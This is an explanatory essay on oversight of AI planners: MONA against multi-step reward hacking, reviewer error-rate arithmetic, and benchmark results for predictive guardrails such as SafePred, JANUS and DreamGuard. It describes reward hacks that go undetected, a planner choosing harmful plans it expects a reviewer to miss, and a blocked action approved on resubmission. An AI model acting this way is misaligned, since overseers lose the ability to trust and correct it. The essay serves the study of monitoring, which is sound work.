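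A reviewer can order a physical test, such as putting old lead pipe in the new water, and use the result to stop a plan without the developer training the planner on it. The danger arises when the developer uses thousands of test results as rewards, because the planner then learns to do whatever makes the tests come out well.

Farquhar and colleagues think an overseer should usually predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, because evaluating a plan is easier than writing one. The overseer could also leave the prediction to a research team or a prediction market. They warn that traders might spot the hint about nationality, correctly predict a high score, and raise the approval without explaining why. A better forecaster can therefore make the overseer's approval worse if it predicts the score rather than whether people would want the result.

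#### What MONA leaves in place

Farquhar and colleagues say that a planner trained with MONA may still know how to carry out an undetectable reward hack, and that MONA only removes the incentive to learn to do so. Training doesn't reward the planner for setting up future rewards, but a language model may already have picked up the habit from human writing. The planner can also still gain reward by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

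MONA prevents only hacks that take more than one step, where a step is everything the agent does before it gets a reward or a response. An AI that writes a 200-step plan in one go has taken a single step, so MONA would not protect against a hack hidden within the plan. Developers would have to break the writing into pieces small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and each piece would need its own prediction.

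Requiring an overseer's approval also limits how good plans can be. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. A planner trained with MONA seldom learns plans better than its overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought had limited effects.

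### The price of a planner without foresight

A planner that does not predict consequences will submit harmful plans more often, and even a good reviewer will approve some of them. Let *a* be the share of submitted plans that are safe, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate.

1. A share 1 − a of the submitted plans is harmful, and the reviewer passes a fraction m of those. Harmful plans that pass make up (1 − a)m of all submissions.
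2. A share a is safe, and the reviewer passes a fraction 1 − f of those. Safe plans that pass make up a(1 − f) of all submissions.
3. The harmful share of the plans that pass is therefore (1 − a)m / [(1 − a)m + a(1 − f)].
4. The planner has to submit 1 / [(1 − a)m + a(1 − f)] plans, on average, for each one that passes.

The earlier table on resubmitting plans uses the same calculation. The figures below are for a reviewer that misses 5% of harmful plans and rejects 10% of safe ones.

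| Safe share of submitted plans | Harmful share of passed plans | Submissions per passed plan | Submissions per safe plan passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 33% | 7.4 | 11 |
| 1% | 85% | 17 | 111 |

When only 10% of a planner's plans are safe instead of 90%, the share of approved plans that are harmful rises from one in 163 to one in three, even though the reviewer's error rates stay the same. To get back to one in 163, the reviewer would have to miss only one harmful plan in 1,620 instead of one in 20. Reducing false alarms would hardly help, because 31% of approved plans would still be harmful even if the reviewer never rejected a safe one.

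The safe share can easily fall to 10% when plans are long. A planner that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all 20 steps of a plan right only 12% of the time.

On familiar tasks the share could be much higher even if the planner predicts nothing. A planner that copies its refuelling steps from old manuals will mostly write safe plans, because the manuals already reflect what their writers foresaw or learned from spills. This probably makes step 4 look more plausible than it is, since the examples that come to mind are jobs that people have done many times. The copied steps don't reflect any foresight about whatever is new in a task, and new tasks need hazard analysis most.

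The formula also does not account for whether a plan works. A leaflet that nobody reads does no harm and can pass review. If only one in ten of the passed plans achieved its purpose, a planner with a safe share of 10% would need about 74 submissions for each plan that worked. About a third of the plans that worked would still be harmful if success and harm were unrelated.

A planner's foresight is useful even when it has the same blind spots as the reviewer. Suppose 90% of plans start out with one hazard each, and the planner and reviewer each miss 10% of hazards. Without the planner's foresight, nearly half of the plans that pass review are harmful. If the planner repairs every hazard it notices, and the reviewer misses 81% of those that remain, as in the earlier example, less than 8% of the plans that pass are harmful. This is because the planner can fix bad plans, while the reviewer can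 only reject them.

### What the division gains

The arithmetic so far treats harmful plans as accidents. A planner that can foresee the effects of its plan and the reviewer's reaction could choose a harmful plan because it expects the reviewer to approve it. The 5% miss rate would then mean little, since the developer would have measured it on plans not designed to deceive the reviewer. A planner that predicts no effects can't deliberately choose a harmful plan that the reviewer will miss, though it may produce one by chance.

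How much this is worth depends on how often a planner with foresight would aim at hidden harm. In the worst case, every plan with hidden harm passes. If all the planner's other plans are safe, 31% of the plans it submits would have to contain hidden harm before its passed plans were as bad as those of the ignorant planner with a safe share of 10%. A developer would probably notice long before the rate got that high.

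Counting plans is misleading, though, if deliberate harm is much worse than accidental harm. Suppose only 1% of the foresighted planner's submissions hid a harm, but each of those did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary accident. The plans that passed would do more than three times as much expected damage as the ignorant planner's. So people who mainly fear accidents have good reason to want a planner with foresight, while those who mainly fear an AI with aims of its own have some reason to accept the extra accidents an ignorant planner would cause. Much of the disagreement over step 4 probably comes from this difference in what people fear.

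The division also helps because a reviewer has to judge only the plan in front of it. The Rubik's Cube, an example Yudkowsky uses for a different purpose, illustrates this. Computer scientists spent about 30 years working towards a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, yet anyone can check a given solution by turning the cube. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about proofs, which can be very hard to find but can be checked with a few hundred lines of code.

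But this advantage is greater when checking that a plan can work than when checking that it is safe. A reviewer can check that a plan can work by following one course of events to the end, but checking that it will do no serious harm requires considering all the ways events might turn out, as a HAZOP team does, and there may be millions of combinations. A proof of safety would let the reviewer confirm this quickly, but someone would first have to find the proof, and a planner that predicts nothing can't supply one.

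People sometimes cannot check even a single course of events. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that proposes a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no human reader can tell how the protein will fold. Software has since made folding much easier to predict by giving readers a better world model than their own.

### Keeping the planner ignorant

Some planners could work without broad knowledge of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would learn only mathematics and computer science and act only on a theorem prover, so it would know little about people and have few ways to influence them. A planner for the hospital's data migration could be nearly as narrow. It would have to predict what each command does to a table of records, but only the reviewer would need to know how doctors behave, to see why a false date of birth might hurt a child.

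Most developers would find it easier to use a general language model as the planner, and the training data for such a model already includes a great deal about people. Drexler notes that language models learn world models, including models of how agents behave, by training to predict text. Instructing a language model to leave the consequences to the reviewer doesn't remove what it has learned. A developer who wanted a planner without that knowledge would have to train one on selected material and accept that it would be worse at any task involving people.

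Even a narrow planner could use the reviewer's predictions to choose its plans. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. Similarly, a planner could submit 100 versions of a leaflet. If the reviewer returned the predicted reaction to each one, the planner could pick the most persuasive without its own model of people.

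The reviewer could prevent much of this by returning only pass or fail, but the planner would still have to guess the rates in the table. For the leaflet, it might be better if the reviewer sent its full forecast to a person at the city's water department, who would decide which faults to explain to the planner.

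## What AI reviewers that predict consequences achieve and cost

Several research groups have built AI reviewers that predict what an agent's next action will do and can stop it. The agents in their tests are ordinary language models that already foresee many of the consequences themselves, so the tests show how much a second prediction adds to the agent's own, and what drawbacks it has. They don't cover a planner that lacks foresight.

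These AI reviewers, called *predictive guardrails*, predict the consequences of an agent's proposed action and can warn about it or block it before it runs. Most earlier guardrails are *reactive*, meaning they judge whether an action looks safe when the agent proposes it. This works for a click on a fraudulent link but less well for harm that appears later.

### SafePred, from proposed action to verdict

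*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. In its main example, an agent setting up a software project plans to change the operating system's version of Python. The change would let the project run, but other programs depend on the old version, including the one that installs software. Repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the system.

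SafePred handles such a proposal as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action, here the change of Python version.
2. A language model acting as the world model reads the current screen, the task, the agent's plan and its last few steps. It predicts what will change on the screen. It also predicts whether the action will help the task, block later steps or do something that nobody can undo.
3. The same model compares these predictions with a list of safety rules and names any rule that the action would break. SafePred converts the broken rules into a risk score.
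4. If the score is within a set limit, the action runs. If not, SafePred blocks it and sends back the reason and a suggestion, and the agent revises both its next step and its overall plan.

SafePred does not forecast a chain of future screens. Chen and colleagues argue that such chains are unreliable, because an attacker or a change in the environment can disrupt them at any point. One of the safety rules requires every action to serve the task, so SafePred can stop an agent that is repeating steps without making progress as well as one that is about to do damage.

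Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the reviewer. They ran two sets of tests: OS-Harm, which has 100 tasks in ordinary desktop software, and WASP, which has 84 tasks on websites where an attacker has planted instructions to mislead the agent. The table compares SafePred to using no guardrail and to HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also used Qwen3-Max.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: kept to the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: kept to the rules | WASP: completed the task |
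|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Safety checks don't usually make an agent finish more tasks. SafePred probably does because it sends back advice on how to proceed, so part of the improvement comes from help with the task rather than from predicting harm.

There is little evidence that predicting consequences prevents delayed harm, which is the reason for doing it. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks in which harm could appear later, for example because the agent stored a password in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail, 41 with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, and all 44 with SafePred. SafePred's advantage is therefore only three tasks, and a language model judged compliance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge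 that existing tests contain few delayed harms.

Foresight also made little difference to judgements of single actions. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred classified 90.6% of actions correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred raised false alarms on 4.5% of safe actions, compared with 2.5% for the reactive model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

The extra work raised the average number of tokens from about 133,000 to 248,000, compared with 159,000 for HarmonyGuard. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge for them. Both guardrails roughly tripled the running time.

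A smaller reviewer would cost less. Chen and colleagues trained one on about 1,500 examples. With it, the agent kept to the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 23%, barely more than with no guardrail. Even these results may overstate the reviewer's performance, because its training examples also came from OS-Harm.

### Training a reviewer to forecast

SafePred normally relies on a general language model's existing ability to foresee consequences. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a reviewer specifically to do this. In their example, an agent plans to install a new graphics driver for one job, but a job it set up earlier works only with the old driver. A reviewer that has forgotten the earlier job would see nothing dangerous in the update.

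The JANUS reviewer, called Vanguard, reads what the agent has done so far and writes a summary of what will probably happen next. It then labels the situation safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, based on the history and its summary.

To create training data, Xiong and colleagues simulated agents at work and cut each run at important decisions, which produced about 75,000 examples. They rewarded a forecast partly for resembling what happened next in the simulation and partly for leading to the right label. Rewarding the right label matters because an otherwise accurate forecast can miss the danger.

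Across four sets of tests, the average share of harmful runs fell from 39.7% without a guardrail to 7.1% with Vanguard. Six other defences averaged 23.0%. The share fell most on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans on a computer, from 84.2% to 7.5%. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on harmless work in only one set of tests, AgentDojo. The agent completed 68% of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks both with and without Vanguard.

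They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using three of the four sets of tests.

| Version of Vanguard | Harmful runs, average | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Makes no forecast when in use | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Never trained to forecast | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Receives a summary of what really happened next | 5.2% | 68.0% |

This is the best evidence among these studies that the content of a forecast matters. The version that never learned to forecast did even worse than the reviewer that was trained to read forecasts and then went without one. Being used to forecasts might explain why the trained reviewer did badly, but it would not explain this difference. The last row also suggests a limit, because Vanguard let about one harmful run in 20 go ahead even with a true account of the future.

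Vanguard had much more difficulty predicting harm far ahead. When it was given only the first quarter of each run, harmful runs averaged 28.0% and reached 49.8% on LPS-Bench. Much of its success in the main results therefore came from evidence that had built up by the time the agent was close to doing harm. This may be good enough for a guardrail that checks every action, since it only has to act before the harmful step, but it would be a serious weakness in a reviewer that had to approve a whole plan at the start.

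### A predictor that takes 25 milliseconds

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail designed to predict consequences with little computation. It summarises the run so far in a fixed-length list of numbers and predicts how those numbers would change if the agent took the proposed action, rather than writing a forecast in words. It uses the result to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up.

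The second score is meant for cases such as an agent that finds a confidential file, moves it to a work folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each action could be routine, but together they publish the file. DreamGuard lets an action pass, holds it when the accumulated evidence looks bad, or blocks it when the immediate danger is high.

A check took about 25 milliseconds on average. When Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on the same tests, each check took between 7 and 19 seconds. For an agent that takes 50 actions, checking would take about one second in total, compared with 6 to 16 minutes for SafePred.

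DreamGuard's accuracy depended heavily on whether the task resembled its training. Lin and colleagues trained it and set its alarm thresholds on one collection of runs, SafetyDrift. On SafetyDrift runs held back from training, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones and raised a false alarm on 3.7% of the safe ones. Judging by these percentages, the test probably included only about 27 runs of each kind. On three other collections, it caught 74–77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 9.8–29.4% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues suggest readjusting the thresholds for each new setting, which would require collecting safe runs from that setting first.

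DreamGuard does not suggest a safer action. Its forecast is a list of numbers, so an engineer cannot read what failure it predicts and check whether that makes sense.

SafePred did far worse in this comparison than in its developers' own tests. It caught between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on up to 44% of safe ones. This comparison used different tests, which measured whether SafePred noticed a dangerous run, not how an agent behaved after getting its advice. Researchers also tend to get better results from their own system than from a rival's. Even so, the gap is too large to treat the original paper's 99% as SafePred's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

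### Optional advice and binding checks

These three papers each introduce a guardrail and report that it works. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of the usual design separately, instead of introducing a new guardrail, to find out whether the predictions are what make agents safer.

They compared three arrangements. With *no prediction*, the planner acted on its own judgement. With *optional advice*, it could ask a predictor about an action and ignore the answer. With *binding checks*, the predictor examined each eligible action, and the planner had to revise any that the check blocked.

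GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B were each tested as the planner. In the main tests, the same model served as both planner and predictor. Stronger models are available, so the results may understate what the best current reviewers can do.

Zhao and colleagues used two environments. HarnessAudit has office work on a computer, with rules about which tools and records an agent may use and where information may go. It scores both rule-following and completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench has simulated household jobs, such as cleaning an electric fan. The last column below gives the share of those jobs that the planner completed and the test could confirm as safe.

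| Planner | Arrangement | Office: rule-following | Office: completion | Household: completed | Household: completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| | Optional advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | Binding checks | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No prediction | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | Optional advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
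| | Binding checks | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No prediction | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | Optional advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| | Binding checks | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| | Optional advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | Binding checks | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

Binding checks improved rule-following on office work for all four planners, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion fell for three of them, most for GLM-5.3-Flash, which also had the biggest gain in rule-following. On household jobs, only Gemini-3.7-Flash became clearly safer. The other three completed slightly or considerably fewer jobs safely than without prediction.

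Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor on household jobs, yet its share of safe completions was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, though the offer of advice might have changed how the planner worked. Compared with that drop, the losses of 0.6 and 1.5 points under binding checks are too small to mean much, while Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is probably real.

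The office results look more reliable. Zhao and colleagues report three scores for Qwen3.5-27B without prediction, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8, a spread of 2 points. Its gain of 8.3 points under binding checks is much larger than that spread, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger.

#### A different model as the predictor

Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's rule-following improved more when it checked its own plans than when either of two other models checked them. If a planner and its reviewer share blind spots, we would expect a different model to be the better reviewer. Binding checks by Gemini-3.7-Flash raised the planner's rule-following by 2.7 points, from 78.8 to 81.5, and checks by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it by 3.7 points, from 77.4 to 81.1. Completion fell by one to three points.

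This result is only weak evidence against the theory of shared errors, because the test involved one planner and didn't measure how often planner and predictor missed the same hazards. The other two models may have been worse at predicting these tasks, or stricter or more lenient about what to block. At most, the result shows that a reviewer from another company isn't guaranteed to be better.

#### Planners that seldom ask for advice

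Optional advice did little to improve safety, partly because planners rarely consulted the predictor. They did so at least once in 25–47% of office runs, but in at most 16% of household runs.

The planners also used the advice poorly. On office work, they changed their next action after 88–95% of consultations, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe never exceeded 20%, and it was zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

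Qian and co-authors (2026) had already found something similar. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of that study, agents seldom use a world model available as a tool, and they may misread its predictions when they do. Making them run a simulation every time did not consistently help either.

A favourable forecast can also make a planner stop checking. In one office run, the planner consulted the predictor before submitting a compliance report because a formal filing could not be withdrawn. The predictor found no violations and gave a risk score of zero, so the planner filed the report. The test recorded a breach of a rule about access to related cases.

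#### What the checks cost

| Arrangement | Tokens per office task | Tokens per household task |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Optional advice | 288,096 | 45,675 |
| Binding checks | 850,448 | 140,806 |

Binding checks used 6.3 times as many tokens on office work and 3.2 times as many on household jobs. The increase is this large because the predictor has to reread the history and the rules for each check, and whenever it blocks an action, the planner has to write another, which also needs a check.

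### Predicting more than one step ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, with seven models. They stopped recorded runs at a certain action and asked each model whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. The models had to look up to six actions ahead for office work, counting the current one, and up to three for household jobs.

Overall accuracy often held up as models predicted further ahead, but this was misleading because most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that calls every action safe is right 90% of the time but catches none of the risky ones. The share of risky actions that a model identified is a better measure, and for several models it dropped sharply after the first action. The models also became worse at naming the rule that the agent would break.

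The fall varied between models. Some recovered part of their accuracy at longer distances, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how an agent's surroundings change, held fairly steady when asked directly about a later action. Specialised training may therefore help, as it seems to have done in JANUS.

The test is also more demanding than hazard analysis. To be right about the sixth action, a model had to predict what the agent would choose to do by then, as well as what the current action would lead to. A reviewer that foresaw a leak of personal data but expected it one action too early would have been marked wrong twice. A full written plan would reduce this guesswork, provided that the agent followed it.

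### When the forecast is nonsense

Zhao and colleagues tampered with the predictions in some tests of binding checks. In one version, they replaced the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the forecast, so that risky actions were labeled safe and safe ones risky. They also tried replacing the forecast with a trial run, in which software carried out the action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result.

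| What Qwen3.5-27B received on office work | Rule-following | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal binding checks | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Rule-following was highest when the forecasts were the opposite of the predictor's actual predictions. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the reversed forecasts produced a perfect rule-following score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

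This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so reversing the verdicts blocks nearly all of them, and an agent that can do so little rarely breaks a rule. Any safety score that an agent can max out by doing nothing should be reported with a task completion score.

In the version with irrelevant explanations, the software still used the predictor's original verdict to decide which actions to block. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without informative predictions, but this result shows only that Qwen3.5-27B could stop taking risky actions without being told why they were risky. It apparently did need the reasons to find another way to finish the job, since its completion score fell by more than ten points. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern, but Gemini-3.7-Flash got worse on both safety and task completion when the explanations were irrelevant.

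Much of the benefit of a binding check therefore seems to come from the stop itself, which makes the planner drop its first choice of action and either try another or, sometimes, give up. A useful experiment would be to block the same number of actions at random. If rule-following rose nearly as much, the predictor's verdicts would add little.

The trial runs suggest that better information can help some planners. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, replacing forecasts with real results raised rule-following from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved completion. The other two planners in this test did not improve in rule-following. Even a correct result covers only one action, so the agent can still break a rule later.

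In one household run, a correct warning failed to prevent a hazard. The planner proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The predictor blocked the action and warned the planner to switch the strip off first. The planner tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. The planner then proposed pouring again. The danger was unchanged, but this time the predictor scored the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 limit, partly because pouring was the point of the task. The pour went ahead and the run failed its safety check. Resubmitting the blocked action got it approved, though the planner had no intent to deceive.

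### Reviewers that do not forecast

If much of the benefit comes from the stop, a reviewer that makes no forecast should also do fairly well. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a reviewer in *StepGuard*. It reads the history and the proposed action and decides whether the action is safe, without first describing what would follow.

Zheng and colleagues built the reviewer's training data from matched sets of runs. They generated a run in which the agent does something unsafe, then went back to that point and generated alternatives in which it refuses or finds a safe way to continue. Because the history is identical up to that point, the reviewer has to learn what is wrong with the action itself. They also included harmless runs with the same tools, so that the reviewer would not learn to treat a tool as unsafe just because agents can misuse it.

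Averaged over two sets of tests, StepGuard, a small model with about four billion parameters, cut successful attacks by 77.3%, while the share of useful work completed fell by only 2.8 percentage points. These results can't be compared directly with Vanguard's because the agents and most of the tests were different, but they show that good training examples can make a reviewer effective without an explicit forecast.

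Forecasts may still be necessary. Attack tests mostly contain actions that are already suspicious when the agent proposes them, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Forecasts should help more with actions like the Python change, which look sensible until someone works out what else depends on the old version. The tests contain few such actions, so there is little evidence for or against forecasts in the cases where they should help most.

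### Error rates in everyday use

Nearly everything a coding agent does at work is harmless, so a larger share of a reviewer's alarms would be false there than in these tests. Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 would do harm, and that the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and rejects 4.5% of safe ones, which is SafePred's false-alarm rate on WASP. It would catch nine harmful actions and raise about 450 false alarms, or 50 for each catch, and programmers would soon stop reading the alarms.

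A developer could make the reviewer more lenient. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% but raised the miss rate to 30%, the reviewer would catch seven harmful actions and raise about 50 false alarms. Many companies would probably prefer that, since their customers notice every interruption but few misses. Xiong and colleagues found the same trade-off in the other direction. One version of Vanguard cut the share of harmful runs from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 68% to 46%.

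A developer's published error rates for a deployed reviewer therefore mean little unless readers know, among other things, whether they count single actions or whole tasks. SafePred's 4.5% is per action and DreamGuard's 3.7% is per run, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 4.5% per action would interrupt 90% of safe 50-action runs.

A reviewer's measured miss rate also depends on where the harmful examples came from. Real accidents are rare, so a miss rate based on them may rest on a few dozen cases. Invented examples are plentiful but may be easier to spot. As with whole plans, the amount of harm that gets through depends on how many harmful actions the agent proposes as well as on the reviewer's miss rate.

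### The temptation to skip the check

Holden Karnofsky, whose argument for tool AI kept people in charge of the final step, has since worried that developers will not keep up such precautions. Separating planning from execution and getting an independent assessment is inherently more complicated, and probably slower, than giving an AI a browser and letting it do the task. While AIs are unreliable, people have a selfish reason to check their work, because unchecked work is too poor to use. Karnofsky expects this reason to weaken as AIs approach human abilities, so people will be constantly tempted to skimp on independent checks.

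One objection is that companies would notice the failures, because code that crashes a website gets attention, people who lose money call the police, and firms don't want lawsuits. Karnofsky replied that there may be downsides users never see. Both can be right about different kinds of harm. A crashed website is obvious within minutes, but if an agent reads records it has no right to see, the finished work may show no sign of it.

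A cheap predictor such as DreamGuard would reduce the temptation, but not if it interrupted more than a quarter of safe runs, as DreamGuard did on one unfamiliar set of tests. In Zhao and colleagues' office tests, the four planners scored between 84 and 90 for completion without checks. Binding checks lowered that score for three of them and multiplied the token bill by six. The checks improved rule-following, but a manager who looked only at the finished work and the bill would not see that improvement.
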